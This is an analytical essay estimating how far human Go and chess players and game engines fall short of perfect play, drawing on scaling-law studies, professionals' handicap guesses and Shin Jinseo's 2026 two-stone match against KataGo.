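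*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested the two engines, both set to a rating of 2850, on positions that included some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish turned 7.5% of the draws into losses. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four sets of positions where this was tested. Stockfish normally searches millions of positions per move, so these figures reflect its evaluation more than its play in a match.

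### Training up to the ceiling

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly in small board games, because they can train players all the way from random moves to perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he could set the rating of perfect play to zero.

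For the best network at each level of training compute, Jones fitted the formula

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400,

where C is the number of computer operations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. The formula applies between the rating of random play and the ceiling at zero. On a 9×9 board it gives:

| Operations used in training | Rating on the sloping line | Rating with the ceiling |
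|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | −1,130 | −1,130 |
| 10^15 | −620 | −620 |
| 10^16 | −110 | −110 |
| 10^17 | +400 | 0 |

Strength rose steadily almost to the level of perfect play and then stopped rising. The first three ratings showed no sign of slowing, so extrapolating from them would have overestimated the fourth by 400 points. A smooth S-shaped curve fitted Jones's results about as well as a line with a sharp corner, so progress may have slowed somewhat just before perfect play.

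In Hex, playing strength rises by about 150 points with each doubling of training compute, whereas Komodo gained less from each successive doubling of thinking time. But Jones chose the best Hex network at each level of compute, while the Komodo matches used one program throughout. When he gave a single Hex network more search, its gains also followed an S-shaped curve. The shrinking gains of one chess engine are therefore weak evidence that chess engines as a whole are approaching perfect play.

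Jones had more success extrapolating from one board size to another. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Results from small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more sizes to the fit. This worked because he knew how strong perfect play was on each of the small boards.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same steady rise in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In Connect Four, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 rating points, until the largest networks came within ten points of a perfect solver. In Pentago, strength also flattened near the level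 of the reference player, but that player was only nearly perfect, combining a strong network with a database of best moves for the first part of the game.

Ten rating points behind a perfect player means an expected score of 48.6%. But without search, even the largest Connect Four networks were still far from perfect at judging positions from random games. The solver wins as quickly as it can and does not steer the game towards positions that a particular network misjudges. A player that did so might have revealed a larger gap than the ratings suggest.

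Playing strength can also stop increasing well below perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on checkers and on Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds. In both games, strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell. Another set of Oware networks, trained with different settings, achieved higher ratings, so the first set had not reached perfect play. The largest networks had become better at judging simple late positions but worse at judging openings, which probably explains the decline.

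### Go on small boards

With perfect play, Black's winning margin on small Go boards varies too irregularly with board size to predict the result on the full board. Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved 5×5 Go in 2002. Black starts in the centre and captures the whole board, winning by 25 points. The accepted margin is only 4 points on 6×6 and 9 points on 7×7.

The professional Go player Li Zhe and his collaborators published an analysis of 7×7 Go in 2015. It wasn't an exhaustive proof, but engines have since supported its result. The analysis suggests that experts with plenty of time can find perfect play on a 49-intersection board. It doesn't measure how many points a champion would lose in a single 7×7 game, and an estimate of the gap between top players and perfect play on the full 361-intersection board would need that figure.

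### Differences from chess and Go

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions and Othello about 10^28, compared with at least 10^44 in chess and 2 × 10^170 in Go. The checkers champion Marion Tinsley could therefore learn a much larger part of what matters in his game than Magnus Carlsen can in chess. A small board can make even a chess-like game manageable. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a 5×5 version of chess is a draw with perfect play, and the proof is short enough for a person to check.

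The solved games also tend to be shorter. In the tests by Neumann and Gros, Connect Four lasted about 25 plies on average and Pentago about 17, while computer chess games average 128 or more. The same accuracy per move can leave a player much further from perfect play in a longer game. For example, if a game is a draw with perfect play and a player has a 2% chance of making a losing mistake on each move, the player draws 77% of 13-move games against a perfect player and is 82 rating points behind. In 64-move games, the player draws only 27% and is 319 points behind.

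Draws make the comparison even harder. About 85% of the games between Tinsley and Chinook were drawn, so a player could choose many slightly inferior moves and still be close to perfect play in rating points. Chess also has many draws, so checkers is a reasonable guide to how draws affect chess ratings. Othello games are drawn only when both players finish with the same number of discs. Hex can't end in a draw, and neither can Go with a half-point komi, so Hex is a better comparison for how small advantages affect results in Go.

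## Professionals' guesses of the stones needed against a perfect Go player

Results on small boards don't show how many points a Go champion loses to mistakes on the full board. Until engines overtook them, professional players were the best judges of this. They liked to guess how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they called God or "the god of Go". Their answers range from two to four.

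### Two, three or four stones

The lowest figure, two stones, comes from Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, written by an amateur who watched the 2016 AlphaGo match in Seoul. It reports that before the match, professionals generally agreed that a top player would have a fair game against the god of Go with a two-stone handicap. Go Seigen, the strongest player of the mid-twentieth century, and Lee Sedol both reportedly gave this answer. Both remarks are second-hand, and the chapter cites no interview or date for either.

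Two stones was a natural guess for these players because it was traditionally about the gap between a 9-dan professional, the highest grade, and a 1-dan, the lowest. The guess puts God about as far above a champion as the champion is above a new professional. The old name for the ninth dan means "one who has entered the realm of gods", and according to Go Magic most 9-dan players sincerely believed they could compete there with a small handicap.

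Bruce Wilcox, an American Go programmer, gave a higher figure in his 1990s book *EZ-GO*. He wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above top professionals, and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without four stones. A reader copied this passage to Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, where BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, tried to find a basis for it. Wilcox doesn't name the professional or the sources of the other estimates, so his report is also second-hand.

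"Three ranks" is ambiguous. Among amateurs, one rank corresponds to one handicap stone, but professional grades are much closer together. If two stones separate first dan from ninth dan, three professional grades are worth less than one stone. Wilcox was writing for amateurs and mentions four stones in the next sentence, so he almost certainly meant three stones.

*Professional Go handicaps* describes it as inconceivable that one professional would take four stones from another. In the old system of long matches, the handicap changed when one player kept winning, and being "beaten down" this way could be a severe humiliation. Professionals who saw handicaps this way may have been reluctant to name a large one, even against a perfect player.

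Others were more modest. Fujisawa Shuko, one of Japan's leading players in the 1970s and 1980s, is often quoted as saying that if God knew a hundred things about Go, he himself knew about six. This is consistent with a guess of two or three stones, because many different moves are worth nearly the same, so a player can know little about the game and still choose moves that lose very little.

### An even match and a safe bet

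Wilcox's three-stone figure is the handicap at which a champion and God would each win about half the games. The four-stone figure is the handicap at which a professional would stake his life on the game, so it implies a better than even chance of winning.

The difference between these handicaps depends on how much the champion's results vary. Suppose three stones make the match even, so that the champion's mistakes use up the whole head start on average. A fourth stone adds about 14 points, and the champion then finishes 14 points ahead on average. Whether that is safe depends on how far a single game can stray from the average. If the final margins follow a normal distribution, the champion's chances are:

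| Standard deviation of the final margin | One stone more than an even handicap | Two stones more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |
| 7 points | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 10 points | 92% | 99.7% |
| 15 points | 82% | 97% |

With a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, one extra stone turns an even match into a nearly certain win. Stones come only in whole numbers, so someone who thinks three is fair and wants to be safe will say four.

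With a 97.7% chance of winning, a player betting his life would still die about once in 44 games, so a very cautious one might ask for a fifth stone. Big losses are also probably more common than a normal distribution implies, because misreading a single fight can lose a player 30 points or more. A professional who would bet his life at four stones may therefore think that three stones, or only two, would make the game even.

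The bet also depends on what kind of god is playing, since a perfect player doesn't have to set traps. A contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?*, a discussion on the Go server OGS, thought that such a player would settle for too little territory early in a handicap game. In the contributor's made-up example, it wins 1% of games against a top human given five stones, while a program that plays for human mistakes wins half. Someone betting his life would have to consider the opponent that plays for mistakes.

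### Working out a guess from lost games

The professionals did not record how they arrived at their numbers. BobMyers tried to derive one from the professionals' own knowledge of how often they found a winning move after losing a game.

Two equal professionals each win half their games. Suppose that in half of the games a player loses, the analysis afterwards finds a move that would have won. A player who found those moves during the game would win another quarter of all games, or 75% in total. In his first version, Myers converted this winning rate into stones using figures he attributed to the American Go Association, in which a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and one two stones stronger wins 97%. Since 75% isn't far from 83%, he concluded that professional analysis is about one stone stronger than professional play. If God is four times as far above professional play as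 the analysis is, God is four stones stronger than professionals.

Other contributors thought 83% was much too high. AlexWeldon pointed out that the usual handicap for one rank is to take Black without giving komi. If one rank were worth 83%, he should win five games in six against an equal opponent when given that advantage, and he didn't believe he could. He cited statistics showing about 65% for most amateurs. The next day Myers switched to 67% for one stone and 83% for two, which made a 75% winning rate worth one and a half stones. He now put God three times as far above professional play as the analysis was, or four and a half stones.

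Myers changed both assumptions at once, which kept his answer close to Wilcox's four. Changing them separately gives a much wider range:

| Winning rate for one stone | Lead of analysis over play | God three times as far ahead | God four times as far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.8 stones | 2.3 stones | 3.0 stones |
| 67% | 1.5 stones | 4.5 stones | 6.0 stones |

The winning rates come from amateurs, who often waste a handicap. Professionals know how to use an extra stone, so it should win them more games. A 75% winning rate would then correspond to fewer stones, so the top row is probably more accurate for professionals.

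DaveSigaty doubted the starting assumption that commentators find a clear win in half of the lost games. He had watched professional game analysis on Japanese television for a year and a half, and the commentators often found improvements, but he didn't think they found clear wins that often. If they find a clear win in a fifth of the lost games, the winning rate rises only to 60%, and Myers's second version gives 1.8 stones instead of 4.5. Sigaty added that if White could have played better, so could Black earlier in the game, and White before that, all the way back to the opening.

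The multiplier of three or four is an even bigger problem because it is another guess at how much better a perfect player is than people, although Myers thought three would be "relatively uncontroversial". Analysis can show which mistakes professionals recognise after a game, but not how many they never notice, and those unnoticed mistakes separate the best human analysis from perfect play.

### Counting errors from Black's winning rate

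Brian, a contributor to a mailing list for Go programmers, tried to estimate unnoticed errors as well. He assumed that Black wins with perfect play when komi is 6.5. But Black won only about 53% of games in title matches between top professionals, so errors must be common enough to offset nearly all of Black's theoretical advantage.

In Brian's model, each player has 130 turns and every error loses the same number of points. The player with fewer errors wins, and Black wins ties. If both players err on 1% of their turns, Black wins about 63% of games. As errors become more common, ties become rarer and Black's winning rate falls towards 50%. Brian settled on an error rate of 9%, or about a dozen errors per player per game. At two points each, a title holder loses 24 points a game. He counted six points to a stone and concluded that perfect players are about four stones stronger than title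 holders.

Six points is roughly komi, which is worth only half a move. In antti's corrected KataGo figures, a two-stone handicap is worth 21.5 points and a three-stone handicap 35, so a loss of 24 points corresponds to just over two stones. That is closer to Go Seigen's guess than to the four stones Brian derived from the same count of errors.

The count is very uncertain. In this model, Black wins 54% of the games at an error rate of 9%. To bring that down to exactly 53%, each player would have to make about 28 errors and lose 56 points, more than a four-stone handicap. If Black's true winning rate were 55%, each player would make only eight or nine errors and lose about 17 points, less than two stones. Even a thousand title games would leave Black's winning rate uncertain by three percentage points either way, so the method can't distinguish between any of the professionals' guesses. The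 model also can't explain why Black won more than half the games if White is the theoretical winner at a komi of 6.5.

Brian's model is more useful for estimating how many more stones a safe bet needs than an even match. If a player makes a dozen two-point errors on average, scattered at random over 130 turns, their total loss has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With one stone more than the even-match handicap, they would then win about 98% of games against a perfect player, which fits the one-stone gap between Wilcox's two figures.

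### What AlphaGo did to the guesses

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol tested professionals' judgement of strength. Before the match, professionals studied the games in which AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. According to Go Magic, they rated it as about a 5-dan professional and thought it would need at least two stones for an even match with Lee. That handicap was at least as large as the one they thought Lee would need against a perfect player. In *8 years later*, Lee admits that he expected an easy victory and regarded the match as a casual experiment, but he lost four of the five games.

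This was a large error, although not all of it was bad judgement. AlphaGo had improved a great deal in the five months between the two matches, and the professionals could only rate the version they had seen. But they were also judging an unfamiliar style by their own standards. A move that looks slack to a professional may be a mistake, or it may be better than anything the professional would have considered. Professionals' guesses about a perfect player have the same weakness, because they can only count the mistakes they recognise.

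At the turn of 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, including Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. During the streak, Ke wrote that people had spent thousands of years refining their tactics, only for computers to show that they were completely wrong, and that perhaps nobody had even touched the edge of the truth of Go. After losing the first game of a match against AlphaGo in May 2017, he said it had become like a god of Go.

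Neither remark includes a number for the gap, and calling AlphaGo a god confuses the distance to the strongest engine with the distance to perfect play. Before 2016, professionals talked about God because no stronger player existed. Afterwards they could compare themselves with clearly stronger engines, but those engines still made mistakes.

### DeepMind's three stones

At the time of Ke Jie's match, DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, announced that the new version was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee. Taken literally, this would have contradicted the old two-stone guess. The older version was already stronger than Lee, so the new one would have been more than three stones stronger than him, and a perfect player would have been stronger still.

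DeepMind soon warned against this reading, saying that the figure came from games between versions of AlphaGo and didn't carry over to games against people. A new version learns partly by playing its predecessors, so it becomes very good at punishing their mistakes. Human professionals make different mistakes, so a three-stone advantage over an older program might shrink to one or two stones against them. The statement is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo had improved, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

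The warning didn't spread as widely as the number. One contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* remembered DeepMind claiming a gap of five stones, and thought the claim might have been about AlphaGo Zero, a later version. If a company's public statement can change this much within a few years, professionals' sayings may also have changed over the decades people repeated them before anyone wrote them down.

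### Shin Jinseo's four-stone bet

One guess from the engine era is attributed to Shin Jinseo. A contributor to the same discussion recalled him saying that he was three stones from perfect play, and quoted him: "I would bet everything I have on a four-stone game against God." The contributor was quoting from memory and gave no date or source, so this guess is also second-hand. Another contributor replied that Shin wouldn't say that today, but didn't explain whether he would now want more stones or fewer.

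If the recollection is accurate, it is the clearest of all the sayings, because the same player gives both an even handicap and a safe one, exactly one stone apart. Shin had grown up studying with engines, so unlike Go Seigen he had spent years seeing which of his moves a much stronger player would reject. In a passage of his autobiography quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, he writes that a truly brilliant move must surpass even the AI's calculations, so he doesn't treat the engine as God.

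An amateur in the OGS discussion reached a similar limit by estimating the margin of victory in points. He doubted that even a perfect player trying to win by as much as possible could regularly beat top professionals by more than 50 points. A four-stone handicap is worth about that much, so a professional who started with four stones would usually win.

### Which guesses held up

The guesses are easier to compare as handicaps that would make the game even, after subtracting one stone from those made as bets. The point values are antti's corrected ones, except for Brian's, since he gave his guess in points.

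| Source of the guess | What it measured | Even handicap | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go Seigen and Lee Sedol, via Go Magic | Even match | 2 stones | 21.5 |
| Brian's error count | Even match | Just over 2 stones | 24 |
| Most estimates, via Wilcox | Even match | 3 stones | 35 |
| Wilcox's unnamed professional | Staking his life | 3 stones or fewer | 35 or less |
| BobMyers's second version | Even match | 4.5 stones | 58 |
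| Shin Jinseo, from memory | Even match | 3 stones | 35 |
| Shin Jinseo, from memory | Staking everything | 3 stones or fewer | 35 or less |

The two-stone guess now looks the least plausible. Go Seigen reportedly asked for fewer stones than Shin, and both can be right only if Go Seigen was about a stone stronger than Shin is now, which hardly anyone believes. Morse told Lantz that the old masters could nearly hold their own among today's top 50 professionals but couldn't match Shin. If so, Go Seigen would have needed more stones than Shin against a perfect player. In July 2026, Shin narrowly won a match against KataGo with two stones. KataGo had limited thinking time and still makes small mistakes, so the result also suggests that two stones are too few against a perfect player.

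If people remember Shin's remark correctly, the guess was still three stones after engines arrived. But it now applies to a stronger player. If today's best professional is half a stone better than the best of the 1990s and is still three stones from perfect play, the champions of Wilcox's day were three and a half stones away, which is more than was guessed at the time.

Someone with little evidence would also be likely to guess three stones, because two sounds boastful and four is more than any professional would take from another. Wilcox's sources may have been right only for that reason. Shin's guess deserves more weight than the others because he could compare his play with a stronger player's every day, though it would deserve still more if a recording or transcript turned up.

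## Handicap matches between Go professionals and engines

Professionals can't play a perfect opponent, but handicap games against an engine can measure part of the gap between them and perfect play. The handicap at which professionals win half their games shows how far they are behind that engine. Most of the evidence comes from two-stone games, including the match Shin Jinseo won against KataGo in July 2026.

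### Two-stone games before 2026

In January 2018, eight months after his match with AlphaGo, Ke Jie took two stones against FineArt, an engine made by the Chinese company Tencent. He resigned after only 77 moves, although some professionals had thought two stones would be enough against a perfect player. A single game is weak evidence of the handicap he needed.

Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, an engine made by the South Korean company NHN. In the first game he had a two-stone handicap but gave 7.5 points of komi, which cut his head start from about 21 points to about 14, or one full move. HanDol misread a fight, lost three important stones and resigned after 92 moves. Lee lost the second game, which was even, and the third, which had the same handicap as the first. He therefore split the two handicap games, but his win came from the kind of blunder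 that later engines rarely make.

FineArt has played far more handicap games against professionals. Nate Morse told Lantz that any professional can challenge it to a two-stone game on the Fox Go server, and that it wins about 90% of these games. He thinks its winning rate is slightly lower against the very best players and higher against average professionals. When professionals win, they usually win by half a point or a point and a half.

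If these professionals score 10%, FineArt is two skill levels ahead of them even after giving them two stones. But Morse's 10% is an estimate rather than a published tally, and the games are casual, with about a minute per move.

KataGo should be at least as hard to beat as FineArt under the same conditions. A contributor to *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a thread on the Go server OGS, recalled analyses from May 2024 in which KataGo had already overtaken FineArt. The contributor also said that FineArt had not improved for more than four years, while KataGo had kept getting stronger.

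### Three stones and more

In the January 2020 forum thread *KataGo new run*, a contributor called iopq said that engines of the time had trouble giving three stones. The contributor thought this might be partly because the engines' style didn't suit handicap games, and that a later KataGo might even beat top professionals while giving them four stones.

The Japanese professional Nakane Naoyuki tested KataGo at about this level in 2024, in a 12-game match whose handicap changed with the results. Fairbairn (2024) reports in *Besu poji besu way to go?* that Nakane won the fourth game with three stones. KataGo, which had 20 seconds per move, resigned at move 270, almost 20 points behind. Fairbairn later added that Nakane had won the tenth game with five stones and the eleventh with four, which brought the handicap for the last game back to three.

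If every result moved the handicap by one stone, as the last few games suggest, Nakane must have won four and lost four of the games from the fourth to the eleventh. All four losses would have come in the five games after his win with three stones. The average handicap over those eight games was between three and four stones, which is a rough estimate of what he needed for an even match.

A public test in Seoul in April 2026 used lower-ranked players and a different engine, GreenSpot. According to the organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), the engine ran on a single RTX 4090 graphics card and played seven professionals. They ranked between 313th and 446th in the world on Go Ratings, or at a similar level on the Korean list. Each had only five minutes plus three 30-second periods, and the handicap changed by one stone after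 each game.

RobertJasiek, pajaro and xela (2026), in the forum thread *Code Name*, discuss the event, and xela lists the results:

| Handicap | Games | Won by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

The three-stone game came last, so the handicaps must have run 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3. The professionals lost two of the first three games and won the next three. These results suggest that a handicap of about five stones would make very fast games even for mid-ranked professionals, but a single different result would have changed the handicap in every later game.

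The quality of play is also in doubt. A contributor to the OGS thread thought the two five-stone losses contained moves no professional should make, such as saving a few unimportant stones instead of at least 30 points of territory. The same contributor suspected a technical problem in the three-stone game. GreenSpot seemed to play many trick moves, and xela wondered whether its developers had trained it to complicate the game even if its moves were somewhat worse in theory. If so, it was closer to an exploiting player than KataGo is, and might give people more stones without being stronger in even games.

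GreenSpot was a test version of the engine BlueSpot. In January, *10 Years Since AlphaGo, Code Name* (Code Name: BlueSpot Operations, 2026) had announced a series of public handicap matches between BlueSpot and top professionals. Such a series would be more informative than the test, especially with longer time limits.

### How the weaker player uses the lead

A professional who receives handicap stones starts ahead and can win without outplaying the engine, by losing points slowly enough. Some ways of playing preserve the lead much better than others, as an experiment with two copies of KataGo shows.

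In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Vargo (2020) first weakened KataGo to 35 playouts per move, which made it about even with an early professional-strength version of the engine Leela Zero. The weakened copy then received handicap stones against a copy with a much larger search. After the first games, KataGo's developer David Wu supplied a version that plays more conservatively when it receives a handicap, and Vargo repeated the tests.

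| Search by the stronger copy, per move | Handicap | Weaker copy's wins, old version | Weaker copy's wins, conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 stones | 11 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| 8,000 | 5 stones | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 8,000 | 3 stones | Not played | 6 of 10 |

In the three-stone games against the smaller search, the weaker copy's score rose from 31% to 80%, a gain of about 380 Elo points, or two skill levels, with the same network and amount of search. Against the larger search, the conservative version won most of its games with three stones, whereas the old version lost most of its games even with five.

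Wu concluded that tests between engines probably overestimate the handicap an engine could give professionals, because people who are ahead also tend to play safely. FineArt's record may overestimate it too, since a professional playing a casual game at a minute per move may not protect the lead as carefully as someone playing for a large prize.

### The conditions in July 2026

Shin's match took place in Seoul, ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. According to Morse, two wealthy Korean Go fans set it up. The three games were played on 17, 19 and 21 July. Shin took two stones in each, and White had half a point of komi.

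Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move throughout and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, the only report of the hardware, says KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, but it is an automatically generated news brief, so this detail could be wrong.

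Most people in the Go world expected KataGo to win. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported that a single win for Shin would have counted as a success, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin said he had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

### How Shin lost the first game and won the next two

| Game | Date | Result |
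|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

KataGo began the first game with a strange move near a corner. Morse says that Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him rather than play the best moves, and defended too much in the opening. Shin then felt he had to make up for it, went too deep into the centre and started a fight. He resigned after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

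In the second game, Shin used his preparation to reduce the space where KataGo could gain points. He chose the "flying knife", one of the longest and most complicated joseki (established sequences of moves in a corner), and each move filled some of that space. Morse explains that KataGo went along with the flying knife because it is very hard to work out during a game, but Shin had memorised the right answers by studying with KataGo.

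The middle of the game was much harder. KataGo attacked, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He calmed down, found the right move and protected his lead through the endgame. The game lasted nearly 300 moves and took four hours and 50 minutes. Morse thinks this was the first time a professional had survived such a fight against KataGo.

In the third game, Shin played for secure territory and avoided large fights, as he had said he would. But at move 80 he attacked to build a large area from the top of the board into the centre. According to Morse, he deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to make the rest of the game easier. He kept counting carefully even when well ahead.

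Shin felt sure of winning before move 100 and didn't expect the territories to change much after that, according to Kim Eun-young's interview in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”* (2026).

Avoiding complications made sense because a simpler board requires fewer difficult comparisons between positions, which engines make better than people do. Morse thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo during the match. But Shin might calculate two quite different continuations, see that both left him seven to nine points ahead, and not know which was better. KataGo judges such positions far more accurately.

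The engine evaluations that accompanied the games roughly describe what would happen if an engine played both sides, so they can make Shin's wins look easier than they were. Guancha reports that he began the third game with a 99% chance of winning, and DoNews reports that his chance never fell below 89% in the second. Yet FineArt wins about nine games in ten from the starting position that supposedly gives Black a 99% chance.

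Shin was the first human to win a match with only a two-stone handicap, under serious conditions, against an engine that everyone accepted was stronger than any human. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* says that on 21 July he became the first human to defeat the engine, KataGo, but he had already beaten it two days earlier, and Nakane had beaten it in 2024 with larger handicaps.

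### What favoured Shin

The time limits clearly helped Shin. In the second game KataGo made about 150 moves at up to 20 seconds each, so it calculated for at most 50 minutes of the 290-minute game. Shin used the other four hours. If KataGo had been able to calculate during Shin's turns too, its total calculation time would have been almost six times as long, although it would have wasted some of that on moves Shin didn't play.

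Nobody has measured how many points KataGo lost because of that restriction. People who ran KataGo at home with larger searches got different moves in the second game, so more time would probably have helped at least in that game. But KataGo already plays far above human level with short searches, and each further doubling of the search usually helps less.

Morse also says the organisers had turned down some of the features KataGo uses for handicap games. He thinks KataGo could have won the second game with its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively. In Vargo's experiment, a similar adjustment for the player receiving stones was worth about two skill levels. The mode for the player giving stones may be worth much less, especially against a human, but it is probably worth something.

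It is somewhat uncertain whether KataGo's handicap mode was off. KataGo's odd move in the opening of the first game was the kind Morse expected from that mode, and at the time he thought it was on. He now believes it was off, but calls it astoundingly unlikely that KataGo would choose this move by chance without it. The organisers could settle the question by publishing the configuration and logs.

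Shin also had much more information about his opponent than KataGo did. KataGo is open source, so he could download it and study its replies before the match. KataGo used no information about Shin's style or memory, which put it at a disadvantage when it chose the flying knife. Morse says that Shin did not use tricks that make the engine misjudge whether surrounded stones are alive, and that KataGo's developers have patched the best-known one.

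### How far the result applies to other professionals

Shin won with two stones, but other professionals might not do as well. If he had an even chance against KataGo at this handicap, the second-ranked player, rated 120 points lower, would win about a third of the time. A professional rated 400 points below Shin would win only 9% of the time, which is close to Morse's figure for average professionals against FineArt.

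The FineArt record is consistent with Shin's win, since an exceptional player with five hours could score 50% even if most professionals win only 10% of their games. Morse's remark about the very best players is harder to reconcile with the record, because their chances against FineArt are apparently only slightly above 10%. Their casual games at a minute per move may understate what they could do in a serious match, or Shin may have been lucky.

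Other players can still beat Shin. He won five of his seven games between 22 April and 12 June 2026 in Go4Go, a collection of professional games. One of the losses was to Wang Xinghao in the semi-final of the LG Cup, an international tournament, five weeks before the match. Shin is strong enough to win most of his games, but his rivals are close enough to him that they could hope to repeat his result against KataGo with a handicap of two stones or slightly more.

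### What three games can establish

Suppose Shin wins each game with the same probability p. He can score 2–1 in three orders, each with probability p²(1 − p), so the total probability is 3p²(1 − p).

| True chance of winning each game | Probability of exactly two wins in three | Probability of at least two wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 38.4% | 89.6% |

A 2–1 win would be quite unlikely if Shin's true chance of winning each game were only 10%. It is about 14 times as probable if his chance is 50% or 80%. The result is almost useless for choosing between 50% and 80%, because it is nearly equally probable under both.

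The standard 95% confidence interval for two wins in three games runs from 9% to 99%. The score alone is therefore compatible with any true chance of winning in that range, including the 10% that Morse gives for most professionals against FineArt.

How much the match should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose that before the first game someone gave an 80% probability to Shin having a 10% chance of winning each game, and a 10% probability to each of the other two possibilities. After the match, they should give the first possibility 22% and the other two 38% and 39%. Even a fairly confident sceptic should now think that Shin probably has a decent chance with two stones under these conditions.

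Professionals who beat FineArt at the same handicap usually win by a point or two, and Morse called Shin's 11.5-point win absurd. A player who was lucky to win at all would be very unlikely to win by that much. But Shin resigned the first game despite having the same head start, which is evidence the other way.

Shin's chance of winning probably also differed from game to game. He played the first game on a mistaken theory about KataGo's strategy, then changed his approach. If he lost the first game mainly because of that mistake, his two later wins are a better guide to a future match. But a loss is easy to explain away after two wins, and the organisers chose a three-game match before anyone knew which game would look unrepresentative, which is a reason to count all three.

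Telling a 50% chance of winning from an 80% chance would take about 20 games. If 14 or more wins counted as evidence for 80%, a player with a true chance of 50% would reach that score about 6% of the time, and a player with a true chance of 80% would miss it about 9% of the time. At one three-game match a year, 20 games would take seven years, and both Shin and KataGo would change in that time.

### Shin's verdict and the next match

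Shin told Kim that an even game against KataGo is still too difficult, and that people struggle to hold out against it even when they play their best. He had chosen the two-stone handicap himself because he saw KataGo as a wall and expected a hard match. The match convinced him that people can narrow the gap.

Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin Jin-seo as hoping to play next time from a less favourable position.

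The sponsors reportedly plan to hold a match every year with the top-ranked player, who will probably be Shin again in 2027. Morse expects the next match to keep the two stones but let KataGo calculate on Shin's time and use its handicap mode. If Shin wins that too, the organisers might let him play Black without giving komi instead, perhaps with the weaker settings again. That would reduce the handicap by one full move, or about 14 points.

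Changing several conditions at once would make the results hard to interpret. If Shin lost in 2027, it would be unclear whether the extra thinking time or the handicap mode had caused the loss. The organisers could instead keep KataGo's settings fixed and adjust komi by a few points after each game, as Morse suggests players can do in practice. After enough games, the komi would settle near the point where both sides win equally often. That komi would measure the gap in points between Shin and that version of KataGo.

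## How far the best Go engines are from perfect play

Handicap games can measure the distance from Shin to KataGo, but not from KataGo to perfect play, because no stronger opponent exists. Nate Morse, in his conversation with Lantz, is fairly confident that KataGo is within one full stone, or 14 points, of perfection, and calls even that generous. He would be surprised if a perfect player with no knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses gained more than komi (7 or 8 points) over a whole game, though he is less sure of this.

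Morse's main reason is that the best engines can barely beat each other. In games between humans, the score swings as players make mistakes of a point or more, while typical mistakes in KataGo's games against itself lose about a tenth of a point. Morse once thought KataGo had missed a clever move 50 moves ahead, which won the game for the other side by two points. The engine's records showed that its search had found the move and that it had played that line anyway, as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point.

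Strong humans still find mistakes in the engines' play. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own games, has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error and shown a better one.

### What a tenth of a point means

KataGo's neural network estimates which moves are likely in a position, who will win and by how much. The search tries promising moves, has the network evaluate the resulting positions and averages the results. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer David Wu describes a 10-point lead as 10 points above what would make the game fair, as far as the engine can judge. The network learned to judge this from games KataGo played against itself, so the lead is roughly a forecast of how KataGo would do against itself.

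With perfect play the final margin is a whole number of points, apart from komi, so no move can lose a tenth of a point. If KataGo's estimate of the margin drops by 0.1 after a move, the move may have had a one-in-ten chance of losing a full point. A hundred such moves would then lose about ten points. But if KataGo misjudges the position both before and after a bad move, its estimate may not drop at all.

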